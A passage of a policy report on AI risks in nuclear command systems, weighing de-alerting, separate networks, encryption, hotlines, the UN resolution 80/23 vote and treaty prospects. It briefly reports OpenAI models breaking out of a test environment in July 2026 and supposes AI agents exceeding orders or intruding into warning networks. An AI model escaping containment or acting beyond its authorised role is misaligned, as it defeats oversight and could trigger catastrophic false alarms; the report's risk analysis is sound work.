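A moratorium on language models in NC3 would be broader but temporary. The best reason for one is that the models Jensen and colleagues tested often gave different answers to the same crisis question. A government could lift the moratorium once models passed a published test of consistency and accuracy. However, staff under pressure may use a model elsewhere and bring the result with them. A moratorium would also conflict with the 2026 orders for the Pentagon to adopt advanced models faster. A state with secure submarines would lose little military advantage by adopting a moratorium alone, but its rival could not confirm that it had done so.

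### Keeping warning channels independent

To protect against shared errors, a state could keep one route from sensor to commander free of trained models. If that is impractical, it could at least make sure the satellite and radar models don't share training data, software or suppliers. This would extend the American practice of dual phenomenology from the sensors to the software that interprets them.

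The state would have to pay to develop and maintain two systems. The system without AI might also miss faint missiles or produce more satellite data than people can handle. In that case, separate models are a reasonable compromise, provided that testers measure how often they make the same mistake, because even a 1 per cent overlap can undermine a double alarm.

A state's own engineers can test for this overlap, but a rival has to trust the result. The rival still benefits, because it is the country the state would attack in response to a false alarm.

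### Making intrusions harder

The National Security Agency wants operators of sensitive American networks to replace vulnerable encryption sooner. For nuclear command, the greatest benefit would be stopping an attacker from passing off false software as a genuine update. The work is expensive because some equipment needs new hardware, and a hurried change could break a working link. Operators could reduce that risk by changing one of several duplicate channels at a time and keeping the others running until they have confirmed that the new one works. A state gains from better encryption even if its rival never adopts it, so no treaty is necessary.

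Separating nuclear networks from conventional ones would reduce the chance that an attack on air defences also disables a nuclear warning system. Schneider points out that this would be expensive because it would require duplicate satellites, ground stations and staff. Military planners would also lose the convenience of shared sensors. Dedicated nuclear systems would be easier for an attacker to identify, although the attacker could no longer claim to have been aiming at something else.

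A rival may doubt that a state has really separated its nuclear and conventional communications. The state could declare a satellite purely nuclear to deter attacks on it, then secretly use it to send conventional messages, which the rival couldn't see. Separation would therefore work best if the state wanted it for its own protection and didn't need the rival to believe in it.

Governments also need to contain their own AI. After OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, Gryazin called for layered barriers to keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their authorised role. He notes that the incident does not show that a language model could get into a nuclear command system. The barriers would still limit the damage if a model inside a nuclear organisation made a mistake, and would reduce the chance of a military's hacking agent accidentally entering another country's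 warning network.

### More time to decide

De-alerting means making nuclear weapons slower to launch. A government could order its commanders not to plan on firing before enemy warheads land. It could also add a physical delay, for instance by storing warheads apart from missiles. Participants in the Rome assembly of July 2026 endorsed lower alert levels and a move away from launch on warning. Gryazin argues that de-alerting reduces the pressure to act on a warning.

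Making silo missiles take an hour to prepare for launch would reduce several AI risks. A president could no longer launch them within the seven minutes in Blair's timetable, even if a faulty classifier or forged data indicated an attack. An hour would have been ample to disprove the alarm of November 1979, which took officers less than six minutes. A government that didn't plan to fire on warning would also have less reason to save three minutes by automating detection.

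The military case against de-alerting is that it would remove an attacker's doubt about whether it could destroy the silo missiles before they launch. Creating that doubt is the main argument for launch on warning. If the warheads were in a few storage sites, an attacker would also have fewer targets to hit.

Critics' most serious objection to separating warheads from missiles is that countries could race to refit them in a crisis. Suppose two countries have each separated 400 warheads and can refit 20 a day. A country that starts three days before the other will have 60 missiles ready when its rival has none. Each side would therefore watch for the first sign of refitting, and a leader who ordered it as a precaution could appear to be preparing an attack. In Schelling's terms, *h*, the value of a successful surprise attack, would rise during the crisis. Cheating would make this worse, and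 it would be hard to detect on submarines, because inspectors could visit silos but could not check submarines at sea without learning their locations.

These objections are much weaker for a state that keeps secure submarines on patrol than for one that relies mainly on land-based missiles. An attacker gains little by winning the race to refit silo missiles if the other state can still retaliate with hundreds of submarine warheads. Verification also matters less than it first appears, because a government that makes the change is less likely to launch by mistake even if its rival doubts the change and feels no safer.

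An order not to rely on launch on warning therefore seems a better first step than removing warheads. It costs almost nothing and would not create a race to put the warheads back on missiles. It is also easy to reverse, which reassures commanders but means a frightened leader could cancel it when it is most needed.

### Pledges not to attack command systems

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), better known as the Rome Declaration, calls on states to prevent cyber operations against nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. A mutual pledge would address the danger that one side secretly disables the other's ability to retaliate, and that a victim mistakes spying for an attack.

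In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January they exchange lists of the sites covered. The agreement is a partial precedent for a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command networks. But violations of such a ban would be harder to detect than the bombing of a reactor, because a successful intrusion may stay secret for years. Exchanging lists of command networks would also help intruders find their targets.

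Negotiators would then have to decide whether the pledge should also cover espionage. If it banned only destructive attacks, a country that found a spying program in its systems would still have to guess whether a destructive attack would follow. If it banned spying too, neither side would expect the other to comply, and each would have to give up intelligence that can reassure it that the other is not preparing to launch.

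A pledge that states mostly kept could even make finding an intruder more frightening. In the earlier example, such a discovery raised the estimated chance of attack to 39 per cent if peaceful rivals often spied, but to 79 per cent if they rarely did. A pledge that cut peaceful spying would move a leader from the first case towards the second. The leader would find far fewer intruders, but would have good reason to take each one more seriously. That would be dangerous if the intruder were actually a criminal, a third country or an AI agent that had exceeded its orders.

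Shared networks also make it harder to agree not to attack warning systems. The United States used cyber and space operations against Iranian communications and sensors in 2026, and would probably want to do the same in a war with a nuclear power. It could hardly promise to leave that country's warning system alone if the same ground stations also supported conventional defences. A pledge would be more realistic after both sides had separated some of their nuclear and conventional networks.

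Even without an agreement, a government could require its leader to approve any operation that might touch a rival's NC3, including spying. This rule would slow its intelligence agencies, and rivals could not verify that it was being followed. But it would make an accidental or unauthorised intrusion less likely, and a leader who had approved an operation could answer truthfully if the rival called to ask.

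### Hotlines, notices and rules for encounters

A hotline lets leaders ask about an ambiguous event before they react to it. Gryazin wants states to test their hotlines regularly, set up new ones where none exist, and agree on how to use them when AI fails or a cyberattack disrupts communications. The equipment is cheap, and a test call shows both sides that it works, but either side can still refuse to answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A leader may also suspect that the caller is lying, so a hotline works better if officials have already agreed what information each side will provide.

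In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately if it saw signs of interference with its missile-warning system that could create a risk of nuclear war. A modern version could cover suspicious software in a warning network, an AI agent that had strayed from its assigned task, or a model that had produced a false alarm. Reporting an incident would reveal a weakness and might alert an intruder that it had been found, so a state might report only the incidents its rival was likely to notice anyway. Even that would be useful, because those are also the incidents that could start a war by mistake.

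Gryazin points to the Vienna Document as a peacetime model. Under it, European and North American states exchange military information and give notice of large exercises. An AI version could begin with voluntary exchanges of information about human control and advance notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. States can partly verify a notice by watching the exercise, but this would tell them little about the software.

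Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems. The model is the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, such as a ban on simulating attacks by aiming guns at each other. New rules might require an underwater drone to keep its distance from a missile submarine, or specify what each side should do if a drone stops responding to its owner. A navy can see whether a drone comes too close, so a rule about distance is easier to verify than a promise about computer code. But a navy that relies on trailing submarines would not want to stop, and the rules would not cover AI agents that operate inside computer networks.

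### The vote on resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mexico had proposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The United Nations recorded votes against it by Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States.

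In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states demand human "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications until nuclear weapons are eliminated. They urge nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that systems with AI will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and to voluntarily tell other countries how they carry out those policies. They also call for common understandings and confidence-building measures.

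The demand covers the whole command system, so it is broader than a promise about "the decision" to launch. However, it does not define control or oversight, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding. The four nuclear powers outside the NPT's definition of "nuclear-weapon States" could say that the request for published policies was not addressed to them.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. Mennesson and Harjani, writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, report the reasons several of them gave.

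| State | Vote | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3 |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves first |
| China | Abstained | Similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out risks beyond NC3 and differences in how states manage and disclose their systems |
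| India | Abstained | None reported |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None reported |

The complaint about benefits accurately describes the text, which mentions opportunities for AI in verifying disarmament but none in nuclear command. But it is a weak reason to oppose human control, which the same three governments had promised in 2022 in words at least as strong. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. If so, they objected less to the principle of human control than to other countries having a say in it.

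The United States objected more explicitly to a companion resolution on military AI in general. Its delegation said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the first on military AI held under UN auspices (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

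Resolution 80/23 also put its subject on the General Assembly's agenda for 2026. In November, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said his country was still leading an initiative to keep humans in control of decisions on weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). Public reports do not make clear whether member states have voted on a successor resolution.

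### The prospects for a treaty

The 2026 NPT review conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). It was an obvious place to do so, because all five nuclear-weapon states belong to the treaty and several had described their policies on human control in reports to the conference.

At a meeting in December, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021, called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the meeting, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The appeal may increase public pressure, but it does not bind the nuclear-armed countries.

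Summits on military AI have included some of those governments. At the first, in the Netherlands in 2023, the United States offered a voluntary declaration with 12 proposals, one of which was that militaries should be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Russia was not invited, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The 2024 summit in South Korea produced the Blueprint for Action. Neither document has a system for checking compliance, but governments that would refuse a binding agreement can still endorse a voluntary one, as Pakistan did with the Blueprint.

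The Rome Declaration calls for fail-safe reviews, longer decision times and a treaty to prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. It came from a meeting of more than 200 people at the Vatican from 14 to 16 July 2026, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). The participants built on the work of the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025), which had met in Chicago a year earlier.

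An agreement against reckless use of AI in nuclear command would be easy to support but hard to enforce, because no government would describe its own use as reckless. A treaty would need a list of forbidden functions, and inspectors would need a way to check whether AI performed them. They could confirm that two officers were on duty in a launch centre, but they would have to examine the software to tell whether the officers relied on a model. Studying the software would also teach inspectors a great deal about how to attack it. Even a full inspection would be out of date after the next software update.

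Recent talks on conventional autonomous weapons suggest how difficult it would be to negotiate limits on AI in nuclear command. In November 2026, opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened an agreement, which left open whether future rules would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Nuclear command is more secret than those weapons, and governments consider it more important to their survival.

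Gryazin therefore suggests starting with confidence-building measures while treaty talks continue. One possible forum is the P5 process, in which the five nuclear-weapon states already discuss ways to reduce nuclear risks. Using this forum would also meet Russia's stated objection that these states should talk first. But it excludes India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, and Horowitz considers two of these four among the states most likely to be tempted by automation.

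### Acting alone and acting together

| Measure | Can a state act alone? | Can a rival verify it? | Does it help against AI-enabled intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe review covering AI | Yes | Only that it took place | Yes, if it includes suppliers and data |
| Barring AI from set functions | Yes | No | Little |
| Moratorium on language models in NC3 | Yes | No | A little, by removing one target |
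| Independent warning channels | Yes | No | Yes, against false data |
| New encryption | Yes | No | Yes, against forged software and logins |
| Separate nuclear networks | Yes | Partly | Yes, and it reduces accidental attacks |
| De-alerting | Yes, with less benefit | Silos, but not submarines | Indirectly, by allowing time to investigate |
| Pledge not to attack NC3 | It can restrain only itself | No | Yes, if rivals keep it |
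| Hotlines and notice of incidents | No | By using them | After someone finds an intruder |
| Incidents agreement | No | Where encounters are visible | No |
| Treaty on AI in NC3 | No | Very little | Only if it covers more than launch authority |

States can take most of the best measures against hackers on their own. Diplomats have concentrated on human control of nuclear launches, which most nuclear-armed governments already accept in some form. A treaty limited to human control could be worth having, but a president could comply with it fully and still act on data that a hacker had altered.

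Acting alone also has limits, because a country can suffer from its rival's mistakes as well as its own. Suppose each of two countries has a one in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake in a given year. If one halves its risk, the combined risk falls by only a quarter. It could reduce the combined risk further by helping its rival avoid errors, for example by publishing methods for testing warning models while keeping its own models' results secret. This would require little trust, since the rival could test the methods for itself.

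A government could begin with a fail-safe review, independent warning and better encryption, while also offering tested hotlines and notice of incidents. Pledges about cyber operations would probably have to wait until some nuclear networks were separate enough for a military to know which ones it had promised to leave alone.
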